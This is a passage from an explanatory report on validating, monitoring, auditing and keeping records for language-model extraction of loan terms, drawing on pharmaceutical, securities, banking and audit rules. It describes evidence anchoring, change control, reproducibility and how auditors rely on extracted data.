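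Section 7, on the test itself, requires the firm to approve a plan in advance, besides the acceptance criteria, that sets out each step and the method of calculation. The firm must justify any departure from the plan, including a failure to use all the test data. Afterwards it keeps the data along with the results so that someone else can repeat the count.

### Independence from unknown training text

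A firm that trains its own model can show which documents it used, but a firm that buys a large language model usually can't, because the vendor trained it on an enormous body of text that outsiders cannot inspect. Drapeau concludes that a firm cannot prove its test data is independent of such a model's training data. To prove this, the firm would have to show that the training data included neither its test documents nor near-copies of them.

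When extracting data, a model may answer from memory instead of from the document. Large US companies often have to publish their credit agreements in stock-market filings, and news reports may repeat the main terms. A model could therefore return the right maturity date for a famous borrower's loan without reading the page correctly, then do worse on a private company's loan. This is especially likely with public test sets, because people post the documents and answers together.

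Private documents are the best protection most organisations have against testing a model on documents it was trained on. If an agreement has never left the bank's own systems, the model is unlikely to have trained on it. Private documents also resemble the bank's real work more closely than any public test set does. Testing a hosted model means sending the documents to the vendor's computers, so the bank still needs a contract that stops the vendor from training on its data. Sending them there also conflicts with a strict reading of Annex 22's ban on copies outside the controlled store.

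The bank can also test the model on documents written after the vendor finished training it, since the model can't have memorised them. The Federal Reserve and the other US bank agencies list a similar method for ordinary models, called out-of-time testing, in which developers test a model on data from a later period than the data they built it with. The bank has to take the vendor's word for when training ended, though, and make sure the model can't search the web during the test. New agreements may also be cleaner than the old scans that make up most of the archive, so a test that uses only new documents may not be representative. The bank should therefore include old private files as well and report the two sets of results separately.

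Altered documents can test directly whether the model is answering from memory. Staff change the maturity date everywhere it appears in a copy of a published agreement, then see which date the model returns. If it returns the original date, that date didn't come from the page. PIC/S would probably want a justification for using altered copies in the main test, but they are useful as an extra check.

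These measures make memory an unlikely explanation for a good result, but they don't prove independence in the sense that section 6 seems to intend. A buyer probably can't do better without access to the training data. Shared wording is a smaller worry. Many loan agreements follow standard templates that the model has surely seen, but future agreements will follow them too, so the advantage will persist in real use.

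### Changes after approval

A test result applies to the system and the documents that the testers used. Section 10 of the draft therefore puts the model, the surrounding software and the whole process under change control. The firm must document every change, decide whether it calls for a new test, and fully justify any decision not to retest. For an extraction system, relevant changes include a new prompt, an extra field in the schema, a different OCR engine and a new scanner. The firm also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes.

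The documents can change while the software stays the same, which is called drift. The draft calls for regular monitoring of both the inputs and the system's performance. Some of this monitoring is easy because it doesn't require a set of correct answers. Software can track document length, language, the share of scans and how often the model returns "not found", and someone should investigate a sudden change in any of these. But a new clause may reverse the meaning of a covenant without affecting any of these measures.

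Performance monitoring requires people to check values, and small samples detect only large changes. Suppose the bank's improved system has an error rate of 0.2%, and staff check one field in each of 500 new agreements every month. They expect about one error and investigate if they find four or more. A false alarm will then occur in about 2% of months. If the error rate rises to 1%, they have a 74% chance of noticing in any given month. If it only doubles to 0.4%, the chance is 14%, and the change could easily go unnoticed for half a year. Military-style sampling plans deal with this partly by switching to stricter inspection when quality seems to decline. The bank could do the same, for instance by checking 2,000 fields the month after staff find three errors.

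A change of use can be as damaging as a change of software. In an article for Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems from written reports. The tool was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When a report lacked words from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool rated the problem low or medium. The quality team approved each rating because each looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site, and some problems turned out to deserve a high rating. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. A bank that extends its system from company loans to mortgages should take the same precaution.

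Hosted models are the hardest case because the vendor decides when they change. The vendor can alter the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters, and customers may not be able to detect the change. Drapeau calls a change-control trigger that the firm cannot observe "a hope", and expects the problem to appear in contracts before it appears in procedures. A buyer can ask for a fixed version, advance notice of changes, and enough time to test a replacement before the vendor withdraws the old version.

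The US agencies similarly expect a bank to understand the design and performance of the models it buys, validate them, and keep checking that they remain accurate and fit for their purpose. The agencies recognise that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but they still expect this work to be done. Their guidance excludes generative AI, but a bank would still struggle to explain why it monitors a purchased credit model more closely than the software that supplies the model's data.

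The bank can also check for unannounced changes by running a fixed set of documents through the system every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Some answers will differ by chance, so the bank should first measure how much they vary when nothing has changed. It shouldn't reuse this set for approval, since the vendor will have received it many times.

When a new version arrives, the old results can shorten the retest. If the new version gives a different value for 200 of the 200,000 fields, its error rate across all of them can be at most 0.1 percentage points higher than before, because where both versions give the same value, both are right or both are wrong. Staff can check just those 200 fields to learn exactly how many errors the update added or removed. The comparison covers only agreements the bank already has, so the bank should still test a sample of new ones before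 relying on the new version for them.

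## Tracing an extracted value back to its source

The bank can learn from testing how often its model is wrong, but not whether a particular value is right. Suppose an auditor doubts a loan's maturity date. The PDF contains a 2024 agreement with a maturity date of 30 June 2029 and, at the back, a 2026 amendment that moves it to 30 June 2031. The model returned the 2029 date and a reviewer corrected it. If the database holds only the final value, the auditor can't see which page that value came from, that the model returned the wrong date, or who corrected it and why.

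### What the record rules require

The most detailed rules come from medicines regulation, where inspectors judge records by principles called ALCOA+. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the July 2025 draft revision of the European rules on computerised systems, says data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. For the loan, "attributable" would mean that the record shows who or what entered the date, and "contemporaneous" that the system noted it at the time. "Original" would mean that the bank keeps the signed agreement or a true copy, not just the OCR text.

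The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under FDA rules. Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of operators' entries and actions. A change must not obscure what the record contained before, so the software can't replace 2029 with 2031 without preserving the earlier value. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself.

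The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the version still in force. Systems that manage data should record the identity of anyone who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data, with the date and time. Because this includes confirmations, a reviewer who accepts a correct extracted value also leaves a trace. The company must also document the reason for changing or deleting any data relevant to good manufacturing practice. However, companies need only consider building an audit trail into the system, depending on the risk.

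The draft revision is much stricter. It requires an audit trail that records who made a change, the old and new values, the time and the reason, and no user may edit it. But section 12.1 applies this to "all manual user interactions", and a language model that writes a maturity date into a database isn't a manual user. Read literally, the draft would require a full entry when a clerk corrects the date but none when the model creates it. The draft's glossary supports a broader reading, since it defines an audit trail as a record that allows someone to reconstruct the creation of a record as well as later changes. A firm would be wise to follow the glossary and give the model its own account, because if the model writes through a clerk's login, the audit trail will list the clerk as the author.

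There may still be time to fix the wording. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text to the Commission. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that in April the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. In late November, Pharmaceutical Online described the revision as a work in progress.

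Brokers and dealers in securities have their own rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rule 17a-4. The rule, published in eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep the written agreements relating to their business for at least three years. A broker that keeps records electronically can store them in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or it can keep a complete time-stamped audit trail from which it can re-create the original of any changed or deleted record. The SEC added the audit trail option in 2023 and expected many brokers to use it to comply with their existing business systems. This option suits an extraction database that staff keep correcting. The audit trail must identify the individual behind each action "if applicable", which makes the rule easier to apply to a record that no individual made.

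Neither the SEC nor FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has retention rules specific to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The article reports on a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and suppliers, who said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. A technology firm convened the panel, but the view fits the text of Rule 17a-4, which defines records by content and use, not by who produced them.

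For banks, the main international text is the Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data, usually called BCBS 239. They are meant for the largest, globally important banks, though national supervisors can apply them more widely. Under the principles, a bank's controls over risk data should be as robust as those over its accounting data. The bank should also reconcile risk data with its sources and document how it combines the data, whether by hand or automatically. The principles cover the flow of data through the whole bank and don't prescribe what to record about a single value, such as a maturity date.

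The EU's AI Act adds logging duties, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

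The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so a provider of payslip extraction software has to work out for itself which events are relevant. Six months is also a short time to keep logs in lending. If a lender extracts a value in January and deletes the log in July, the log is gone before anyone audits that year's accounts.

### One record for one loan field

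The bank in the example can borrow from these rules to design its record, even though it isn't a drug maker or a broker and its company loans fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list. The table shows what that record might contain for the disputed date, and whether any of the rules would call for each entry in the sectors they cover.

| Entry | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | A code beginning 9f2c, calculated when the PDF arrived | Good practice |
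| Page and evidence span | Page 12, "The Maturity Date is 30 June 2029" | Good practice |
| Raw value | 30 June 2029 | Good practice |
| Normalised value | 2029-06-30 | Annex 11 requires tests that a change of format doesn't alter the meaning; keeping both forms is good practice |
| Model, prompt and schema versions | Vendor's dated model name, prompt 14, schema 6 | Annex 11 requires controlled changes to the system; noting the versions in each record is good practice |
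| Time of extraction | 14 September 2026, 10:42 UTC | Rule 17a-4's audit trail; Part 11 for operators' actions |
| Automatic checks | Quotation found; date valid and later than signing | Annex 11 requires checks on data exchanged between systems; keeping each result is good practice |
| Reviewer, action and time | M. Keller changed the value on 15 September 2026, 09:05 UTC | Annex 11; Rule 17a-4's audit trail; Part 11 for the time |
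| Old and new values | 2029-06-30, then 2031-06-30 | Part 11; Rule 17a-4's audit trail; draft revision of Annex 11 |
| Reason | The amendment on page 131 replaces the date | Annex 11 and its draft revision |
| New evidence span | Page 131, "30 June 2029 is replaced by 30 June 2031" | Good practice |

The rules require a record of most of what people did to a value, but very little about where it came from. They assume that someone entered the data from a nearby record or that an instrument produced it. An inspector could argue that "original" and "accurate" imply a link to the source page. But none of these texts requires a quotation beside each value, and a company could have a perfect change history for a number that nobody can find in the document.

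The file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, so if the bank recalculates it three years later and gets the same result, the PDF is almost certainly the one the model read. For related purposes, PIC/S suggests printing a hash on the page when someone signs an electronic record on paper, and using checksums to verify data moved to an archive. A fingerprint can't show that the file was the right one, and a second scan of the same paper agreement will have a different fingerprint even if the text is identical.

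The last row is easy to forget. If a reviewer enters the 2031 date without replacing the evidence, the date will appear beside a quotation from page 12 that contradicts it. The software should therefore prompt for new evidence whenever someone changes a value, just as the draft revision of Annex 11 would require it to prompt for a reason.

Even at a generous two kilobytes each, records for the bank's 200,000 values would take up only about 400 megabytes, so cost is a weak reason to leave entries out. Confidentiality is a better reason for restraint, because evidence spans copy parts of the source document into another database. For payslips or medical notes, that database needs the same access controls as the documents.

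A record also needs to be searchable to be useful. The draft revision of Annex 11 rejects "flat and locked files" and requires a complete electronic copy, including the audit trail, that an inspector can search and sort. An auditor could then list every maturity date that staff changed without new evidence. PIC/S recommends targeted reviews by colleagues who didn't do the work, rather than a reading of the whole trail, with particular attention to the reasons for changes. If a supplier hosts the record, the contract should let the customer keep control of the data after leaving, as the draft requires of manufacturers.

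### How software ties a value to the page

Connecting a value to the passage that supports it is sometimes called evidence anchoring. The legal review system that Hübers and colleagues published in November 2026 is a good example because it runs its checks after the model has answered. Applied to the loan, the system would work as follows.

1. OCR and layout software turn the PDF into text and keep the page and position of each paragraph and table.
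2. The model receives this text along with a list of questions. For each question it returns an answer, an account of how it got there, and one or more verbatim quotations with page numbers.
3. Other software searches the parsed text for each quotation.
4. If the software finds the quotation, it looks up the matching lines on the page. Their coordinates tell the review screen where to draw a highlight.
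5. If it can't find the quotation, it draws no highlight, and the lawyer can see that nothing has verified the model's citation.

The third step, an ordinary text search, makes the evidence useful. A language model can make up a convincing clause as easily as a convincing date, and any page number it supplies is also generated text. The search finds a quoted clause only if those words are in the document, however convincing they sound.

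The search needs some tolerance, since line breaks, hyphens and curly quotation marks can differ between the model's quotation and the parsed text. But "The Maturity Date is 30 June 2029" and "The Maturity Date is 30 June 2039" agree in 32 of 33 characters, so a rule that accepts a 95% match would accept a date that is wrong by ten years. A sensible rule ignores spacing and punctuation marks that carry no meaning, but requires an exact match for every digit, decimal separator and minus sign, and for words such as "not".

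The model should also quote enough of the sentence to identify one place in the document. A quotation of only "30 June 2029" may match the repayment schedule, a guarantee and the insurance clause. The software should record how many matches it found. If there are several, it can use the model's page number to choose between them, or leave the choice to a reviewer.

A failed search is a good reason to check a value, but it doesn't prove that the value is wrong. The models that Lee and colleagues tested sometimes restored the normal spelling of scrambled words. If a model corrected a misprint in its quotation, an exact search would fail even if the extracted date were right. In a law firm, where someone reviews each answer, a missing highlight may be enough warning. A bank with 200,000 values needs software that stores "quotation not found" as a result and sends the value to a person, because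 nobody will otherwise open the document and notice that the highlight is missing.

How well this works in practice is still unclear. Hübers and colleagues had an expert compare 41 answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched. By the binomial method, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 7%, and the researchers call the sample too small for a robust estimate. More importantly, the expert didn't assess the quotations. The researchers cite earlier work on regulatory questions in which a model given no source passages cited nothing and misstated obligations, yet scored nearly as high on an automatic measure of answer quality as a full system that looked passages up. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that the citations are correct, and a buyer should test the two separately. For each sampled field, the tester can record whether the value is right, whether the quotation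 is on the page, and whether the quotation alone would justify the value.

### When a quotation isn't enough

The disputed maturity date would pass every step above, because page 12 contains the sentence the model quoted. A text search can't detect that page 131 overrides it.

The bank can reduce the problem by asking a further question about every critical field, such as whether a later passage amends the clause, and storing the evidence for that answer too. This is harder when the amendment is in a separate file. Hübers and colleagues plan to add a function that matches amendments to their underlying agreements. Until a system can do this, a highlighted passage in an old agreement may show terms that no longer apply.

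Text recognition causes a different failure. Suppose page 12 is a poor scan and OCR reads 2029 as 2023. The model accurately quotes "30 June 2023" from the OCR text, and the search finds the quotation because it uses the same text. Neither step checks the printed page. A reviewer can catch the error if the screen shows the highlighted page image, as in the system by Hübers and colleagues. A screen that shows only the parsed text would display 2023 as both the extracted value and the source. For critical fields, the bank could also run a second OCR engine on the small area around the evidence span and flag any difference in the digits. This takes little processing, though both engines may misread a smudge in the same way.

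Some correct values have no span of their own. Suppose three lenders commit €10 million, €8 million and €7 million, and the agreement never states the €25 million total. The record should hold the three amounts, a span for each and the formula, so that anyone can redo the sum. It's safer for ordinary software to add them, since the model then only has to find the amounts. A maturity date defined as "five years after the Closing Date" needs similar treatment, with one span for the definition, another for the closing date, and a rule for what happens if the result falls on a weekend.

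Deductions are harder to record because they may not follow a formula. The legal system's "inferred" label covers both deductions and changes of format. Turning "30 June 2029" into 2029-06-30 is routine and easy to check, but concluding from a lender's address that English law governs the contract is a guess about the contract's legal effect. Reviewers will see the label so often on harmless dates that they may stop noticing it. Storing the raw and normalised values separately solves this, since "inferred" can then be used only for answers that go beyond what the document states.

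Missing values are the hardest to trace, because a document that names no guarantor contains no sentence to quote. The record of an empty field has to state which files and pages the system read, whether OCR failed on any of them, and which question the model received. For the loan, an auditor can open the file and check the entry "not found on pages 1 to 137, all readable", but could not check a blank cell.

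A field may also be empty because the question was never asked. The legal system has a separate list of questions for each type of document, so if it files a guarantee under insurance, it may never run the question about the guarantor. Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting step on two sets of documents from real German takeovers, 149 documents in all. With GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode, the first label was right for 98.1% of documents in one set and 95.2% in the other. With the smallest model they tried, without reasoning, it was right for 66.5% of the first set. The system has a separate label for files it can't open or read. A database should record these cases separately as "not found", "not asked" and "unreadable", since only "not found" is information about the contract.

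### Rerunning the model and reconstructing what it did

When an auditor questions an old value, they want to know what the system returned on 14 September 2026 and what happened next. The bank has to reconstruct those events from records it made at the time, because running the document through the model again only shows what the system returns today.

The record rules require reconstruction, but they don't require the software to produce the same answer twice. PIC/S defines an audit trail by its ability to support reconstruction, and Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to be able to re-create an original record after it is changed.

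The difference matters with language models because a second run can give another answer, as it did in the public health study by Simmons and colleagues. Suppose the bank's model returns 2031 for this loan in 70% of runs and 2029 in the rest, and the stored answer is 2029. An auditor who reruns the model once will probably get 2031, and might conclude that someone tampered with the record. Getting 2029 wouldn't prove the record is genuine either. Even a system that reproduced 99.9% of its values would give different answers for 200 of the bank's 200,000 fields, without anyone having altered them.

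A hosted model may not be available to rerun, because vendors withdraw old versions. A bank that runs a frozen open model on its own computers can store the model file, the settings and the surrounding software, and often get the same output again. It still has to keep the text that OCR produced, since a newer OCR engine would give the model different input. Even then, small numerical differences between computers can sometimes change an answer.

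One provision of Rule 17a-4 does accept a rerun. Brokers must keep for 18 months the reports they use to look for unusual activity in customer accounts, or be able to produce them promptly on request. If the computer system has changed, the broker may run the old data through the current system and explain each change that affected the report. If the broker can't reproduce the report in any format, it must supply the parameters it used at the time. This works reasonably well for a conventional report that lists all transfers above a set amount, because the parameters and the data determine the result. A prompt and a model name don't determine an extracted maturity date in the same way, so it is more important for a bank to keep the output than to keep the prompt and model name.

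The stored output should be the model's complete response, before any other software parses or normalises it. If the response contains "10.000" and the database contains 10, the bank then knows that the conversion caused the error, not the model. Systems that read a long document in parts, like the legal one, need to keep the answer from each part as well as the reconciled one. For the loan, the part with page 12 would produce 2029 and the part with page 131 should produce 2031. If the bank keeps only the final answer of 2029, it can't tell whether the model missed the amendment or found it and then chose the wrong date. It therefore won't know whether to improve the model's reading or the rule for which passage prevails.

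The same applies after review. The legal extraction system records the lawyer's corrected value, comment and assessment. Hübers and colleagues don't mention keeping the model's original answer, the model version or the time of each step, and a law firm preparing a report for a client may not need them. A drug company subject to Part 11 would have to preserve the original answer once it had become part of a regulated record. The bank also has a practical reason to keep the original answers, because it can compare them with the corrections to measure the model's errors without running a separate test.

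Reruns can still help diagnose the error. Running the disputed agreement ten times would show whether the model gives the 2029 answer rarely or often, and so whether staff should check other amended loans. Rerunning only the last step on the stored OCR text can narrow down where the error arose. The bank should save these runs as new entries with their own dates and versions, and never replace the September answer with them.

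## What auditors must establish before relying on extracted data

A good record shows the bank's auditor where an extracted interest rate came from. The auditor still has to decide whether to rely on the rate, because these rates determine the interest income in the accounts the auditor must give an opinion on.

Either the bank or the auditor may extract the data used in an audit. The bank may give the auditor a list of 10,000 loans whose terms its own model extracted, and the auditor then needs to know how far to trust the bank's system. The auditor may also run a model on the bank's agreements to test that list or to choose which loans to examine. The audit firm is then also responsible for the model's errors and has to show that using it was a sound audit procedure.

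### What counts as good evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. If the bank is listed there, its auditor must follow the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, which requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficient means that there is enough evidence, and the auditor needs more where the risk of a material error is higher. Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant and reliable, and collecting more of the same evidence can't make up for poor quality. For example, running one model over the same agreement ten times doesn't produce ten independent pieces of evidence.

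Relevance depends on what the auditor is trying to establish. An auditor who picks loans from the database and looks up their agreements can find wrong terms and loans that don't exist, but won't find an agreement that the system skipped. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with the signed agreements and look for each one in the database. The data also has to be detailed enough for the test. An average interest rate for each branch is little help in testing the rate on a single loan.

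The reliability of evidence depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above the company's internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. Original documents rank above copies and scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over their conversion. An extracted interest rate has been converted from paper to scan to text to database field, so by itself it is weak evidence of what the borrower signed.

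The auditor can avoid relying on the bank's files by writing to the borrower to confirm the rate and maturity date. A reply could reveal an amendment that nobody filed. Asking the bank's data team how well the model works provides much weaker evidence, and under AS 1105 such inquiries are never sufficient by themselves. If a supplier's accuracy report includes disclaimers, the auditor must consider how much they reduce its value. Forgery is a separate problem, since a model can accurately extract a false rate from an altered PDF. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document isn't genuine.

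In most other countries, the auditor would follow ISA 500, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), or a national version of it. ISA 500 also requires sufficient appropriate evidence. When auditors use information that the company produced, they must consider whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough. The IAASB published a draft revision in August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The draft includes a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment", as the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* explains. The board has kept to general principles rather than setting rules for particular technologies. The existing ISA 500 still applies, as the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the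 target for the final text.

### Data that came from outside the company

When an auditor uses information that the company produced, paragraph .10 of AS 1105 requires the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

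Paragraph .10A is part of the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), which deal with software that analyses electronic data. The PCAOB stated that the amendments don't address matters specific to AI. They apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so they cover calendar-year companies starting with 2026.

It isn't obvious which paragraph covers the bank's extracted loan terms, because the borrower signed the agreement but the bank's software produced the database entry. One commenter told the PCAOB that companies can process external information so much that it becomes their own. In the PCAOB's example, though, an auditor compares purchase order data from a company's system with the customer's original order, which is very close to checking an extraction. The choice of paragraph makes little difference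 to the work, since under either one the auditor can compare values with the originals or test controls.

It does matter for an exception that the PCAOB added later. In July 2025 the CAQ, which represents US audit firms, wrote that its members had unanswered questions about paragraph .10A and that some doubted they could comply (CAQ, 2025). In September the PCAOB issued its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), under which the board won't object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a "remote possibility" of a modification that makes the information unreliable. The auditor must base that conclusion on the risk of error in the accounts, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work.

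The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) illustrates the exception. In one example, suppliers send invoices as PDFs and the company stores them unchanged. Each invoice is small and the risk is low, so the auditor needs no separate test. In another, the company converts a daily feed of customer payments from its bank into a format its accounting system can store. The risk is moderate, and the auditor must test the data or the controls because of the conversion.

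By this reasoning, the signed loan agreement might qualify for the exception if the bank stores the PDF as it arrived. The extracted interest rate shouldn't qualify, because it has been through more processing than the payment feed, and if a model gets 1% of fields wrong, an unreliable value is much more than a remote possibility. The PCAOB distinguishes harmless changes, such as putting a European date into US format, from deletions or improper alterations of key data, which can be accidental. In extraction, a harmless change can easily become a harmful one. If the software misjudges the original format, it will read 04/05/2029 as 5 April instead of 4 May.

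### Testing the output or testing the controls

To test the output, the auditor compares extracted values with the signed agreements and their amendments. Under AS 1105, the auditor can test every item above a chosen amount, such as all loans over €10 million. This would catch the wrong rate on the €50 million loan, but the auditor can't project the result to the smaller loans, which need their own sample. One comparison can test both a calculation and the reliability of the data behind it. In the PCAOB staff's income tax example, the auditor does this by checking the company's list of tax rates against the tax authorities' websites. Similarly, an auditor who reads the agreements to check interest income also tests the extraction.

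The auditor can sometimes check extracted data against payments without reading the contract. The misread rate on the €50 million loan implies €4.75 million of interest a year, but bank statements would show that the borrower paid €2.25 million, the amount due at the true rate. This check can miss the error if the bank bills borrowers from the same database, because the borrower may have paid the wrong amount and the payments would then match the misread rate.

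The auditor tests the controls around the extraction system. These include automated checks built into the software, reviews by staff, and general IT controls, which govern who can use and change a system.

| Control at the bank | How the auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| Only approved staff can change the prompt or the schema | Compare the list of people with access against the list of approved staff |
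| The bank tests each new model version before using it | Pick version changes from the log and look for the test results and approval |
| Software flags any value whose quotation it can't find in the document | Submit a value with an invented quotation and see whether the software flags it |
| A second person checks every critical field | Repeat the check on a selection of agreements and compare the results |

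An output test gives direct evidence about the extracted values, whatever caused the errors, but only weak evidence about values the bank extracts next month. Controls testing can cover a whole year of extraction, but it is less direct because a control can work as designed while the data is wrong. For example, the quotation check doesn't catch the outdated maturity date on page 12. Staff reviews are also hard to test by observation because people may behave differently when an auditor is present, a limitation that AS 1105 notes.

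Output testing is probably the better starting point for the bank's 10,000 existing agreements, because the bank extracts data from them once and the auditor can compare the finished data with the contracts. If the bank later extracts data from new agreements every day, the controls matter more, particularly those over changes to the prompt and the model. An auditor would often combine the two and test less of the output where the controls are good.

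This choice is sometimes limited. According to the PCAOB, auditors may need to test general IT controls and automated checks anyway when a significant amount of the information behind an item in the accounts exists only in electronic form. Auditors of larger US listed companies must also report on internal control, and they may be able to reuse that work for .10A. Small companies may have no formal controls to test. The PCAOB says their information can still be reliable, but the auditor has to consider how the missing controls affect the rest of the audit.

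### When the auditor runs the model

An auditor who extracts data directly from the loan agreements depends less on the bank's system but adds another source of error. An imperfect model can still help find the bank's errors. Suppose the bank's database contains 10 wrong interest rates out of 10,000, and the auditor's model gets 100 wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the two sets of rates will differ for about 110 loans. Staff can read those 110 agreements and find nearly all of the bank's 10 errors. Reading 110 agreements picked at random would give them only about a 10% chance of finding even one.

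The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), makes a similar argument in general terms. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty AI output if the whole procedure still leaves less risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives would. The FRC also cautions that a tool that covers every item may provide less conclusive evidence about each one. In the loan example, a match between two models is weaker evidence than a person's reading of the contract. If the bank and the auditor use the same model, both may return the outdated maturity date, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

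The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes it as the first of its kind from an audit regulator. One of the guidance's invented examples is a system that extracts data from revenue contracts.

1. Software splits each contract into numbered sections.
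2. A language model extracts terms that may signal risk, such as refunds or contingent payments, and cites the section for each.
3. Where a term needs interpretation, the model evaluates it with a separate prompt.
4. Ordinary software turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

The model refers low-confidence cases to a person, but nobody reviews its classification of each contract. The audit team only considers whether the overall result fits what it knows about the company. The FRC reasons that the model's performance in testing is a good guide to its performance in use, because no later review improves the results.

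This is defensible because the extracted terms only decide which contracts the auditor examines, and the auditor still tests those contracts properly. The weakness is that the team may never open a risky contract that scores low. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs of risk in contracts the tool didn't select. A firm could go further and test a few of them, as lawyers do with an elusion sample.

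In another of the FRC's examples, a model summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The fictional firm in the example considered a more complex system that might make this unnecessary, but doubted that current models were consistent enough. Accurate output can also mislead an auditor who misunderstands what it covers. The FRC describes a tool that summarises the lease terms in a set of contracts. If the auditor thinks the summary covers the whole contracts, nobody might look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

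### The experienced-auditor test

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* also requires an audit file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

A note reading "AI tool used to check interest rates, no problems found" would fail this test. A better note would state that the team extracted the rates from all 10,000 agreements, compared them with the bank's database, read the 110 agreements where the two differed and found 10 errors. It would identify those agreements and explain what the errors meant for interest income. If the team inspected significant contracts, the file should include copies or abstracts of them.

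AS 1215 doesn't mention prompts, model outputs or reasoning traces. The PCAOB decided in 2024 that software-based analysis needed no extra documentation rules because the general test in AS 1215 already covered it. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) is more specific and divides the paperwork between the file for each audit and central records that the firm keeps about its tools. The middle column below applies the AS 1215 test to each item.

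| Item | Under AS 1215 | Under the FRC's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Keep it if a reader couldn't otherwise tell what the model had to do | On the audit file, where applicable |
| Model and tool version | Keep it if it is needed to understand the procedure | On the audit file, or centrally if software blocks unapproved versions |
| Output | Keep it if it supports a conclusion | The file explains how the team used it; for repeated runs, the team decides whether to document each one |
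| Reasoning trace | Keep it if the auditor relied on it, or noticed that it contradicts a conclusion on a significant matter | Not on the list |

A prompt that an auditor writes for one client is part of the audit procedure, so it belongs on that client's file. A firm can reasonably keep a standard prompt centrally and record on the client's file which version the auditor used. In the FRC's contract example, the file contains the reasons for using the tool, the contracts the tool selected, the risk signals in each and the tests that followed, while the rest of the documentation stays in central records.

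The retention requirements are least clear for reasoning traces. Suppose a trace mentions the amendment to the maturity date but the model returns the old date. An auditor who notices this inconsistency must resolve it and, if the matter is significant, keep the evidence. AS 1215 does not require the auditor to save thousands of traces that nobody read. But a separate SEC rule requires auditors to keep other records from an audit that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. Traces could fit that description, so a firm should determine whether they do before its software deletes them.

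US auditors must complete the audit file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days they may add documents, recording a date, a name and a reason for each, but may not remove any. If the file doesn't show that the team did the work, an oral explanation alone isn't enough evidence that they did.

The FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time away from work that improves the audit. If a language model finds information and the auditor checks all of it against the cited sources, the auditor may need to document less about the tool, because the conclusion no longer depends on it.

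### How much explanation an auditor needs

The FRC's 2025 guidance defines explainability as how well people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, which doesn't require understanding its internal workings. An explanation may be approximate, and the software may produce it afterwards, as long as it suits the auditor's use of the tool. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants similarly wanted "sufficient explainability for the tool's intended use".

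The guidance illustrates this with an invented audit of a listed retailer. A tool looks for unusual journal entries in the company's ledger, because some may be fraudulent. The audit firm decides that its staff must be able to see which features made an entry unusual, so they can choose suitable follow-up tests. If the firm uses a neural network, it adds software that estimates which inputs most influenced each result. The FRC accepts this even though such estimates don't describe how the network actually works internally.

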